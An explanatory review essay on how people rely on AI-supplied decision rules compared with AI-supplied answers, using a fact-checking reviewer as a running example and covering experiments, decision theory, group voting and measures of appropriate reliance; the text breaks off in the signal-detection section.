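# Reliance on AI-supplied decision rules versus AI-supplied answers

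## What relying on a rule means, and how it differs from relying on an answer

Reliance on AI is the extent to which people let an AI system's output shape their decisions. Researchers have mostly studied it in one setting, in which an AI system recommends a decision about a particular case and a person accepts or rejects the recommendation. But people also ask AI systems for general guidance, such as how to recognise a fraudulent email or what to check on a used car, and then decide each case themselves. Researchers know much less about reliance on such guidance.

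Suppose a reviewer checks AI-written texts for factual errors. An AI assistant can give her an answer, which is a verdict or recommendation on one particular case, such as "this text is wrong". Or it can give her a decision rule, which is a general instruction that a person applies to cases without getting the answer to each, such as "distrust any text whose cited source you cannot find". Heuristics, tips, checklists and rubrics (lists of criteria a rater uses to judge an output) are all decision rules.

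### The basic terms

Suppose one text cites a 1931 pamphlet that survives only in a town archive, and everything the text reports from it is true. The reviewer follows the rule, searches for the pamphlet, finds nothing, and distrusts a sound text. This case is an exception, meaning that the rule was correctly applied but gave the wrong result. A rule can fail on one text and still be good advice for the pile as a whole, whereas a wrong answer is a misjudgment of a single text.

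Compliance means following a rule or answer, whether or not it is right. An override means knowingly departing from a rule or answer in a particular case, so a reviewer who forgets the rule or never gets around to searching has not overridden it.

Over-reliance is following AI help when it is wrong and the person could have done better without it. The reviewer over-relies on an answer if she rejects a sound text on the AI's word when her own reading would have cleared it. She over-relies on the rule if she rejects the pamphlet text although she could have worked out that old archive material is rarely online. Under-reliance is rejecting AI help when it is right and would have improved the decision. For example, she passes a text with an untraceable source because it reads well, and the facts turn out to be invented. Appropriate reliance is following AI help when it improves the decision and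 not otherwise.

Researchers judge reliance in different ways. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three views. Under the "traditional" view, any acceptance of wrong advice is over-reliance. The "appropriateness" view, which dates from 2023, also requires that the advice changed the person's decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applies this stricter test, counting over-reliance only when a person first decided correctly and then switched to follow wrong advice. The rarer "dominance" view is based on whether the technology's influence on the final decision did good or harm.

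The choice of view matters when the reviewer would have misjudged a text on her own and the AI makes the same mistake. The traditional view counts this as over-reliance, while the appropriateness view excludes it because the advice did not change her decision. All three views also assume that the AI gives advice on each case, so none of them applies to rules without some changes.

### How much each form of help leaves to the person

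Answers and rules are two of several levels of help, which range from leaving the reviewer almost nothing to decide to giving no help at all.

| Form of help | What the reviewer gets | What she still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | "This text is wrong." | Accept or reject the verdict |
| Answer with explanation | "This text is wrong, because its source cannot be found." | Weigh the reason, then accept or reject the verdict |
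| Decision rule | "Distrust any text whose cited source you cannot find." | Look for the source, reach the verdict, watch for exceptions |
| Evidence alone | Each claim in the text beside the matching passage of its source | Decide what the evidence shows |
| No help | The text | Everything |

The table is ordered by judgment, not by accuracy or effort. Evidence alone may require less work from the reviewer than the rule, since someone else has done the searching. The rule is above evidence alone because it determines in advance what she should conclude from a missing source.

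Writers on AI design usually divide this series in two. Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, separate "end-to-end" recommendations from "process-oriented" support, which helps people solve the task themselves. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, contrasts a "recommend and defend" approach with "pre-conclusive" tools, where the person uses the AI while reasoning but draws the conclusion. A decision rule fits awkwardly into either scheme because it leaves the person to draw the conclusion about any given text but already supplies half of that conclusion.

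The evidence on moving down the series is mixed and does not yet cover the middle. In an experiment by Zhang and Reicherts, people chose investment funds to suit a client. One language-model tool recommended funds, and the other commented on a plan that the participant had written first. People with the commenting tool reached slightly better diversified portfolios with fewer trades, but participants were evenly split on which tool they preferred, and they found the recommendations easier to act on and a better source of new ideas.

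*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared two kinds of help on 122 questions about which the model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and made no significant difference where it was wrong. People who worked through subtasks without seeing any model answer did not show this pattern. On the questions the model had right, they did about 25 points worse than the top-two group, and so somewhat worse than people with no help. Withholding the answer therefore lowers the risk of over-reliance but can also lose the benefit of a good answer, though neither experiment gave people a rule.

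### Why an explanation is not yet a rule

"This text is wrong, because its source cannot be found" explains only one verdict, though it sounds much like the rule. The missing source may have been one consideration among several, and the AI might well pass the next text with a missing source. If the reviewer generalises from the explanation, the resulting rule is her own, and nobody has checked it. She can also ignore the explanation and accept the verdict, whereas with a rule she has no verdict until she has looked for the source.

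Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, show how an explanation can fail to help people judge the case itself. They had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people overrode about the same share of wrong advice with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). Mishra and colleagues point out that the explanations described how the system had reached its advice but added no evidence about the car.

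Another part of the experiment comes closer to reliance on a rule. Some participants also saw the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and of the specifications. When the two assessments agreed, these participants followed right advice more often than people who saw only the combined verdict (80.0% against 70.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (25.0% against 37.5%). Yet the researchers had designed the task so that agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right. Participants may have made up a worthless rule, "follow it when both parts agree". The experiment cannot show whether they did, and Mishra and colleagues leave open why agreement had this effect.

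### Rules and delegation as second-order strategies

The idea that people choose between rules and advice is older than AI assistants. In *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998) note that people look for ways to avoid making decisions because deciding is burdensome and error-prone. A first-order decision is an ordinary one, such as whether a particular text is wrong. A second-order decision is the choice, before the cases arrive, of a strategy that removes or simplifies first-order decisions. They argue that a sensible person tries to limit the combined burden of making decisions and making mistakes.

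A rule, in their sense, settles all or nearly all results in advance. It therefore catches some cases it shouldn't and misses others it should, judged by the reasons behind it. The reviewer's rule catches the truthful pamphlet text and misses a text that cites a real, easily found article but misquotes it.

A presumption is softer, and someone using one acts on an assumption until something shows that it does not hold. It differs from a rule with listed exceptions when information is short. If the reviewer's rule is "distrust texts with untraceable sources, except where the source exists only on paper", and she cannot tell whether the source exists only on paper, she can apply neither half of the rule. Under a presumption of distrust, she can reject the text until somebody produces the paper source.

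Standards, such as "distrust poorly sourced texts", settle less in advance than rules and leave most of the work for the moment of decision. Heuristics are mental short-cuts, such as trusting a familiar publisher. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit list them separately from rules, but a heuristic that an AI puts into words for someone to apply is a decision rule in the wider sense used here. Taking small steps means making a limited, reversible decision now, such as flagging the text and asking its author for a copy of the source. Delegation hands the decision to someone else and ranges from consultation to full authority. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit also list routines and picking at random.

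Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that following an AI's answer is delegation. They complain that research on trust in AI treats whether the delegate deserves the job as the whole decision. An AI can also help someone choose a strategy, as it does when the reviewer asks for a rule. She delegates the choice of rule but applies it herself. Sunstein (2023) notes in *Second-Order Decisions* that delegates, such as tax authorities, often work by rules themselves, whereas here the delegate gives the rule to the reviewer.

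This arrangement changes who does which part of the work. Sunstein classes rules as "High-Low", with much thinking beforehand and little on the spot. Delegation is "Low-High", with little thinking beforehand and possibly a heavy burden later for whoever takes on the decision. A reviewer with an AI-supplied rule skips most of the thinking beforehand and then has only a fairly mechanical check to make, which is attractive when there are 500 similar texts to review. But people learn why a rule holds and where it stops applying by working it out, so a reviewer who skipped that work may be slower to see what is odd about the pamphlet. The theory makes this plausible but does not prove it.

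### Four steps in using a rule

Using a rule well takes four things, and a person can fail at any one of them while managing the rest.

1. Seeing that the rule covers the case. The reviewer's rule applies to texts with untraceable sources. If a source turns up at once, the rule has no bearing, and a reviewer who then passes the text as accurate is following a different rule that nobody gave her.
2. Applying it correctly. She has to search competently. If she mistypes the title and finds nothing, she will reject a sound text through no fault of the rule.
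3. Overriding it at exceptions. She has to notice something about the pamphlet text that the rule leaves out, and be willing to act on it. Knowing the reason for the rule helps. Language models that invent facts often invent references too, and an archive catalogue entry for the pamphlet removes much of that suspicion.
4. Judging well later without it. Independent judgment is the ability to reach a sound decision, and to notice faulty help, from one's own reading of the case. Researchers can examine it with an unaided test, which is a test of the person's decisions with no AI help present, before or after a period of help.

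With an answer, the AI has already recognised and applied whatever matters in the case. The person only decides whether to override it, often with little more than her own impression of the text to judge it by. A rule leaves the recognising and applying to her, which adds ways to go wrong, and a wrong final decision does not show which step failed.

Rules also complicate the unaided test. An answer applies only to the text it was given for, but a reviewer can remember a rule and apply it to new texts without the AI. A reviewer who scores well unaided may therefore be judging for herself or applying the rule, and the test can distinguish the two only if it includes texts on which the rule fails.

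### What is known about answers

People often follow wrong answers from AI, though how often depends heavily on the setting. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people puzzles with an intuitive but wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot (GPT-4o, a model from 2024) secretly primed to give the right answer on some puzzles and the intuitive wrong one on others. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. That figure overstates the chatbot's effect, because many would have made the same mistakes without it. The change in accuracy is a better measure of over-reliance. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right, compared with 31.5% for those with it when it was wrong and 71.0% when it was right. In a later experiment, payment and feedback on each puzzle reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. A machine-written summary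 in the OECD's *AI Advice Reduces Human Judgment and Accuracy, Increases Overconfidence* (2026) describes a French and Italian study in which flawed AI answers cut people's willingness to admit ignorance from 44% to 3%, and their accuracy from 27% to 9%. Expertise gives only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly, but only 45.5% when a simulated AI suggested the wrong category. Results from court work are more encouraging. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes and gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost by trusting the wrong ones.

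Under-reliance is common too. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, drawn mostly from studies published between 2019 and 2024. When people's own judgment conflicted with correct advice, they adopted the advice in only 34% of cases. When they were right and the advice was wrong, they kept their own choice in 80% of cases. This looks like the reverse of the chatbot result, probably partly because of timing. Berger and colleagues counted cases in which people's own judgment already conflicted with the AI's, whereas the puzzle-solvers could ask the chatbot before forming a view. A rule may help here because the reviewer has to examine something about the text before any verdict exists.

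These experiments gave people answers, so they can only suggest what happens with rules. They leave open whether people given a rule follow it and depart from it in the right cases more often than people given answers do, and whether their independent judgment improves or declines while they use it. Answering either question requires solving a measurement problem, because a rule doesn't come with a verdict on each case that a researcher could compare with the person's decision.

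## What theory predicts about errors when people apply AI rules

Statisticians, psychologists and philosophers argued about rules long before AI could supply them. Their arguments lead to predictions about the errors people will make when they apply an AI's rule, but these predictions are mostly untested. Few studies compare rules with answers directly. Some experiments have given people machine-found rules, but most of the relevant evidence comes from people who received answers or general training.

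### Testing a rule before anyone uses it

A rule is a fixed sentence, so people can read and test it before using it for a real decision. Suppose the reviewer's editor wants to know how often the rule "distrust any text whose cited source you cannot find" wrongly rejects a sound text. He randomly picks 59 past texts with untraceable sources, and a specialist checks every fact in them and finds errors in all 59. If the rule failed on 5% of such texts, the chance of seeing no failures in 59 texts would be 0.95^59, or about 0.0485. He can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. If the sample included one failure, he would need 93 texts to reach the same conclusion. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, he would need 299 texts without a failure.

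But the editor can also sample an answering AI by checking 59 of its verdicts, and the statistics are identical. A rule's real advantage is that people can read it. An editor who reads this one may think of the archive pamphlet before it turns up and look for similar texts, which a list of verdicts would not help him do. Imitative generalisation, a proposal for overseeing AI with machine-found guidance that people can read, relies on a similar advantage. The rule also stays as it was when he tested it, whereas the company behind an answering AI may replace the model.

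The results of either test hold only while new cases resemble those tested. If the editor starts commissioning local history, texts that cite paper-only archives may rise from one in a hundred to one in three, and he can't learn anything about them from the old sample. Some problems can't be tested this way. Benk and Sokol distinguish small-world problems, in which people can list the possible situations and outcomes, from large-world problems, in which they cannot. Checking facts against sources is close to a small-world problem, but deciding whether to change careers is not. An editor who wanted to test an AI's rule for career changes could not say which of 59 past changes had been mistakes.

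### A skill the person keeps

The main psychological argument for rules comes from work on public policy. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) distinguish nudges, which steer behaviour (such as automatic enrolment in a pension plan), from boosts, which build competence (such as teaching simple accounting rules for financial decisions). An AI's rule could be a boost, because the reviewer can use it again on another publisher's texts.

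Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff also distinguish boosts from nudges by whether the effect lasts. The effect of a successful boost should persist after the intervention ends, while behaviour reverts when a nudge ends. They add that some boosts are short-term and improve performance only in a specific context, and a rule on a card beside the reviewer's screen may be one of these. *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar distinction for rules that algorithms find. A decision aid shows people the strategy while they decide, whereas a tutor trains them until they can apply it alone. Becker and colleagues chose the decision aid partly because training on a simple task rarely carries over to the more complex problems of real life. This is a difficulty for the boosting argument, which depends on the skill carrying over.

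They also give a reason for having a machine find the rule. Finding a strategy that balances good decisions against time and effort is harder than finding the best decision in one case, but following the strategy may take very little effort. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff note that heuristics can fail in the wrong environment, and that good performance depends on matching the tool to the situation. A reviewer who is given a rule but not told where it works therefore has only part of the competence needed to use it.

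### What a short rule leaves out

Any short rule ignores most of what is in a case. Suppose 100 of 500 texts are wrong, including 60 of the 62 with untraceable sources. A reviewer who follows the rule rejects all 62, and only 2 of them are sound. But if she passes everything else, she passes 40 wrong texts whose sources she found easily. The editor would not have found these errors in his test, because he sampled only texts with untraceable sources.

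Ignoring some information can improve predictions. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff describe research in which simple heuristics sometimes predicted better than methods that used more information and computation. A long formula can fit chance patterns in past data that a short rule leaves out. But a short rule can lead to errors when the information it omits matters to the case at hand.

A flawed rule also repeats the same error in every case the flaw affects. A tired reviewer makes mistakes on many kinds of texts, but a reviewer whose rule fails on paper-only sources will keep rejecting the same local historians. An AI that supplies answers can have a consistent flaw too, though it is harder to see from the verdicts. Once somebody notices the mistake in a rule, the editor can add a line to correct it and recheck the texts it affected. The editor can tell much less from a single wrong verdict about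 where the other errors are.

The effect on attention is harder to spot. Benk and Sokol observe that second-order strategies work by restricting what a person has to consider. If the reviewer has ten minutes per text and spends eight looking for sources, she has two left to check whether the text quotes them correctly. Someone who accepts an AI's answer at least knows she has accepted it, but this reviewer did the work and reached the verdict herself. The decision may therefore feel like her own independent reading, even though the rule determined most of the evidence she saw.

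### When several people share the same help

Organisations often guard against individual mistakes by asking several people. Suppose five reviewers judge each text and the majority decides. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right on 32.77% of texts, exactly four on 40.96% and exactly three on 20.48%. The majority is therefore right on 94.2% of texts.

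If all five reviewers mechanically apply one rule that is right 80% of the time, they always agree, so the majority is also right 80% of the time, no better than one reviewer alone. The same happens if all five blindly accept one AI's answers and those are also right 80% of the time. In both cases, the group gains nothing because everyone relies on the same unexamined source, so a rule is no worse than an answer in this respect.

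People seldom apply rules perfectly, though. If each reviewer independently misapplies the rule on 10% of texts, reversing its verdict, a single reviewer is right 74% of the time and the majority is right 79.5% of the time. Voting corrects most of the misapplications but not the errors caused by the rule itself.

Majority voting can be less accurate than relying on a single reviewer. Suppose the reviewers make no slips, each independently spots 30% of the exceptions, and nobody overrides the rule where it is right. One reviewer is then right 86% of the time, but a majority vote is right only 83.3% of the time, because colleagues who missed the exception usually outvote the one who saw it. Such a group would do better to investigate every objection than to count votes.

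Real people's errors overlap even without a shared rule or AI. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) measured how often all three people in a group were wrong. When labelling images, this happened 39 times as often as it would if their errors were independent. It happened 2.7 times as often both when judging emotions in recorded clips and when forecasting events. The 94.2% is therefore an upper limit that real reviewers would probably fall short of.

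The forecasting data also include a test of whether people who share a method share more errors. Forecasters who had received the same randomly assigned training shared no more errors than forecasters with different training (a ratio of 1.00). Pairs on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams, although forecasters may not have been assigned to teams at random. So people can share a method without sharing more errors. But forecasting training leaves much more to the user's judgment than a rule such as "distrust any text whose cited source you cannot find." The more a rule leaves to judgment, the more its users' errors should resemble those of the trained forecasters, whose shared training did not increase their shared errors.

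Shared AI help can also reduce shared errors. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people without AI were right 67.8% of the time. Their majority was right 70.5% of the time, but would have been right 75.6% of the time if their errors had been independent. Their score for shared errors was 47.1, compared with 41.3 for people who had AI help only in training and 25.7 for people who had it only during the task. The AI probably corrected mistakes that many of them would otherwise have made together. The five-reviewer calculation assumes that people follow blindly, which these participants evidently did not do.

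### Keeping human and AI judgments apart

If shared help makes judgments less independent, one remedy is to collect the human and AI judgments separately. Berger and colleagues studied one such procedure, the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's verdict. If they agree, the verdict stands. Otherwise, a second person breaks the tie, also without AI advice.

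Write *H* for the accuracy of each person and *A* for the accuracy of the AI. If all errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability

*HA* + *H*(1 − *A*)*H* + (1 − *H*)*AH*.

The terms cover the cases in which the first person and the AI are both right, in which only the person is right and the tiebreaker agrees, and in which only the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees. If all three are right 80% of the time, the final answer is right 89.6% of the time, with an average of 1.32 human judgments per text. By comparison, a person with 80% accuracy who forms a view and then sees the AI's answer will be right 82.2% of the time if she adopts correct contrary advice 34% of the time and resists wrong advice 80% of the time, as people in the ten datasets did.

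The gain is smaller in real data. Berger and colleagues recombined recorded decisions from their ten datasets, and the tree was more accurate than AI advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. Against AI advice with explanations, it was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons and less accurate in three. Those three came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, in which unaided people were barely better than chance and so made poor tiebreakers.

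The gain depends on the AI being right most of the time, as it was in 77% of cases. Tiebreakers sided with a correct AI 71% of the time, twice the rate at which people adopted correct advice. But they rejected a wrong AI only 47% of the time, far less often than people who saw the advice after forming their own view. When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than AI advice. Overall, the tree needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. It may still require less human effort than asking people alone. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) finds the procedure up to 10 points more accurate than a human majority vote, with 28% to 44% fewer human judgments.

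None of the people in these datasets used a rule supplied by an AI. If both reviewers mechanically applied such a rule, and the AI's answers followed the same rule, the tree would contain only one judgment and accuracy would fall back to 80%. This could happen even if an organisation hid the AI's answers from its reviewers to keep their judgments independent.

### The broken leg

So far the reviewers have mostly followed the rule whatever they saw. In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' judgment with statistical formulas, described a case where people should override a formula. The formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Because the formula doesn't account for the injury, anyone sensible would disregard its prediction for that evening.

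People tend to treat too many cases as broken-leg exceptions. Overriding a rule improves accuracy only if it corrects more errors than it introduces. Suppose the rule is right on 400 of 500 texts, and a reviewer overrides it on 40 of the 100 failures and 60 of the 400 successes. Accuracy drops from 80% to 76%, even though she overrode 40% of the failures and only 15% of the successes.

Let *r* be the share of cases the rule gets right, *c* the share of its failures that the person applying it overrides, and *s* the share of its successes that she overrides. With two possible verdicts, overriding raises accuracy only when (1 − *r*)*c* is greater than *rs*. The more accurate the rule, the clearer the evidence of an exception must be for overriding to help. If the rule is right 80% of the time, she must be more than four times as likely to override a failure as a success. If it is right 95%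 of the time, she must be more than 19 times as likely.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) examined how judges used an algorithm's recommendations in bail decisions. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have done, and most did no better than random. According to the working-paper version, the other 10% beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness, so some judges do know relevant things that it doesn't take into account. These judges were overriding answers, though, and a reviewer with a rule has one advantage over them because she can see exactly which factors it includes. If she knows that the source survives only on paper, she also knows that the rule ignores this. A judge who hears something troubling about a defendant may not know whether the algorithm has already counted it, and may count it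 twice.

### When a borrowed rule becomes one's own

Telling a real exception from one that only seems justified probably requires some grasp of why the rule holds. Philosophers draw a similar distinction in ethics between believing a moral claim because someone said so and understanding why it is true. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, describes understanding as a set of abilities. A person who understands why a claim holds can follow an explanation of it, explain it in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reason, and supply the reason for the conclusion. She can also do the last two in similar but not identical cases.

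The important cases for an AI's rule are those similar to the ones it covers. If the reviewer understands that her rule works because language models often invent references, she can work out that a real journal cited with an impossible volume number is suspicious for the same reason, though the rule doesn't mention it. She can't work this out if she has only memorised the rule. Hills argues that this kind of understanding, like know-how, takes practice and usually isn't passed on by testimony.

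Philosophers dispute parts of this account. Some hold that understanding why something is true is just knowing why it is true. Hills replies that even those who treat know-how as a kind of ordinary knowledge accept that it is hard to pass on by telling. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can provide understanding when it is cooperative rather than mainly deferential. By analogy, a reviewer who questions the AI about old or obscure sources might come to understand the rule faster than one who copies it down.

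Hills's worry about trust is also mainly moral. She assumes that nobody objects to trusting a friend on an ordinary factual matter, so borrowing a rule about references is not shameful. Even in ethics, trust is sometimes the better policy. Hills recounts Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism and can recognise blatant cases but is bad at applying the word to new ones. Jones thinks he should believe the women who tell him that certain men are sexist. A reviewer who is equally bad at applying the rule to new cases may do better with the AI's answers until she has had more practice.

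Adding a reason to the rule may not be enough to produce understanding. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, had 663 people consider everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 as agreed or to a stranger for $300. The advice, from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, always favoured the selfish choice. It shifted people's judgments no further when it came with good reasons than when it came with none. Absurd reasons, such as that laptops resent a low price, pushed people the other way, though the researchers had not predicted this. The researchers suggest that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and then defer to it. The experiment measured changes of mind about single cases, so it can't show whether anyone understood the reasons, but it does suggest that people may accept a sensible-looking explanation without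 using it.

### Predictions that separate rules from answers

For a fair comparison, the rule and the answers must be right equally often, preferably on the same cases. Otherwise one group may do better only because it had better help. When the comparison is fair, five predictions follow from the arguments above.

1. When a case contains a decisive fact that the rule leaves out, people with the rule will override correctly more often than people with a wrong answer, because they can see that the rule ignores it. Telling the answer group which facts the AI considered should shrink the difference.
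2. After learning of one failure, people with the rule will catch more of the later failures of the same kind. If both groups improve equally, being able to read the rule matters less than its defenders think.
3. People with the rule will spend more time on the evidence it names and less on everything else than people with no help. They will therefore miss some errors that unaided people catch. They will also rate their decisions as more independent than people with answers do, even when their errors overlap just as much.
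4. Once the AI is gone, people who had the rule will beat people who had answers on ordinary cases. On exceptions they will do no better, and perhaps worse, unless they have practised on varied cases and learned why the rule holds.
5. Combining separate human and AI judgments will help less when the people use a rule from the same AI, even if they never see its answers. The loss should be greatest for strict rules and smallest for loose ones that leave most of the judgment to the person.

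## How to measure appropriate reliance on a rule

To test these predictions, researchers need a way to score how appropriately people rely on a rule. They can start from the measures developed for reliance on AI-supplied answers.

The main measures record what people do, not how they feel about the AI. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) treats over-reliance as a behaviour and trust as an attitude, and one can change without the other. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), people predicted strangers' incomes with advice from one, three or five simple AI models. People with three models felt less in charge of their decisions than the other groups did, but none of the five measures of reliance differed significantly between the groups.

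### Agreement and switching

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the AI's answer. If the reviewer judges 100 texts and agrees with the AI on 85, her agreement rate is 85%. But those 85 include any texts she would have judged the same way without the AI.

The switching rate avoids this problem by using two decisions on each text, one before she sees the AI's answer and one after. It is the share of initial disagreements in which she changes to the AI's verdict. If she first disagreed on 30 texts and then switched on 15 of them, her switching rate is 50%.

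The agreement rate and the switching rate can lead to different conclusions about the same people. When Tsuchiya and Baba's participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, the agreement rate rose from 80% with one AI to 85% with five. Neither the switching rate nor any other measure of reliance rose significantly, so Tsuchiya and Baba did not count the higher agreement rate as greater reliance.

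For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between her first estimate and the advice. If a reviewer first guesses that a text has 10 errors, the AI estimates 20, and she settles on 14, her weight of advice is 0.4.

None of these measures accounts for whether the AI was right. The reviewer who switched answers on 15 texts may have corrected 15 mistakes or made 15 new ones.

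### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures of appropriate reliance. Both require a person to make a first decision, see the AI's answer, and then make a final decision.

- Relative AI reliance = initially wrong decisions that the person corrects after right advice ÷ all initially wrong decisions followed by right advice.
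- Relative self-reliance = initially right decisions that the person keeps after wrong advice ÷ all initially right decisions followed by wrong advice.

Suppose the reviewer first misjudges 20 texts that the AI gets right, then corrects 12 of them. Her relative AI reliance is 60%. If she also correctly judges 10 texts that the AI gets wrong, and keeps her verdict on 7 of them, her relative self-reliance is 70%. A perfect score is 100% on both.

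Both scores leave out texts on which the reviewer's first decision matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. This exclusion is sensible, but it leaves some harm unmeasured. If the AI makes the same mistake as the reviewer, she may become more confident and stop checking.

The two scores can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw explanations based on the case's features, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. Tsuchiya and Baba found a similar trade-off in the income task. When all three AI models agreed, people corrected 90% of their own mistakes but kept only 21% of their right decisions when the advice was wrong. When the models were split, those figures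 were 46% and 60%. The two scores don't show whether the trade-off was worth making, because that depends on how many texts of each kind there are.

The scores also count as the AI's effect some corrections that people would have made anyway, simply because the experiment makes them look at the text again. A group that judges every text twice without help would show how often this happens.

### Why decision quality is a separate matter

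Counting only right decisions can hide differences in reliance. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical AI that is right on 70% of cases. People who cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones follow half of its answers, and their accuracy is 50%. Two kinds of explanation each raise their accuracy to 60%.

Two explanations can lead to the same accuracy even when people rely on the AI differently. With one, people follow only 30% of the AI's answers. They override every wrong answer, but also many right ones. With the other, they follow 90% of the answers, and every override is a mistake. The first group needs to accept more advice, and the second needs to stop overriding or learn when to do it.

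Accuracy can even rise when people have learned nothing about when to follow the AI. If an AI is right with probability *p* and a person follows a share *A* of its answers at random, her expected accuracy on a task with two possible verdicts is

*Ap* + (1 − *A*)(1 − *p*).

If the AI is right 70% of the time, someone who follows half of its answers is right 50% of the time, and someone who follows 90% is right 66% of the time. Whenever the AI is right more than half the time, anything that makes people more compliant will raise their accuracy.

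This probably happened in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, where the AI was usually right. Explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when people saw a single verdict and by 3.8 points when they also saw the AI's separate assessments. Mishra and colleagues warn against taking the higher scores as evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

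### Following too often and following in the wrong places

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a contradiction in earlier research. When people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they appear to rely on the AI too little. Yet when researchers count the mistakes, they often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which is usually defined as over-reliance.

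Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes two problems. A person may misjudge how often the AI is right, or she may know how often it is right but fail to use the information she has about each case. They define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own. They then compare her results with those of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and always chooses the answer more likely to be right.

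Suppose the reviewer and the AI disagree on 100 texts. The AI is right on 90% of the 50 technical texts and 40% of the 50 about local history. An ideal decision-maker follows the AI on the technical texts and the reviewer on the others, and gets 45 + 30 = 75 right. Always following the AI gets 45 + 20 = 65 right.

The actual reviewer follows the AI on 70 texts, of which 40 are technical and 30 are local history. She can expect to get 61 right. An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow the AI on exactly 70 texts would choose all 50 technical ones and 20 others, and get 71 right. The reviewer's shortfall of 14 texts therefore has two parts:

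- Reliance loss is 75 − 71 = 4 texts, which she loses by following the AI too often.
- Discrimination loss is 71 − 61 = 10 texts, which she loses by following it on the wrong ones.

Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the maximum possible gain from combining the two judgments, which is 75 − 65 = 10 texts. The reliance loss is then 0.4 and the discrimination loss 1.0. Advising this reviewer to be more sceptical in general would address the smaller loss. To reduce the larger one, she needs help recognising which texts the AI handles badly.

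Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments published between 2019 and 2021, so the AI systems in them are old. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Following the AI too often lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another, which asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from adding their judgment, so the experiment had little chance of showing people and AI doing better together.

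The losses are only indirect evidence about beliefs. A reviewer may follow the AI too often because she overrates it, or because she is in a hurry. The ideal decision-maker's performance is also hard to estimate when every text is different. Treating the outcome of each text as knowable overestimates that performance, while grouping similar texts may underestimate it. Guo and colleagues use the two estimates as upper and lower bounds.

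### Signal detection

Signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a signal from noise, offers a simpler way to separate the two problems. Berger and colleagues apply it to advice that conflicts with a person's own view. They count following correct advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm. The hit rate therefore equals relative AI reliance, and the false-alarm rate equals 100% minus relative self-reliance.

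Two numbers summarise the rates:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −0.5 × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(80%) is 0.84 and *z*(20%) is −0.84. Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well the person tells right advice from wrong, and it is 0 when she follows both equally often. The criterion, *c*, measures her general tendency to follow or refuse advice, and it is negative when she leans towards following and positive when she leans towards refusing.

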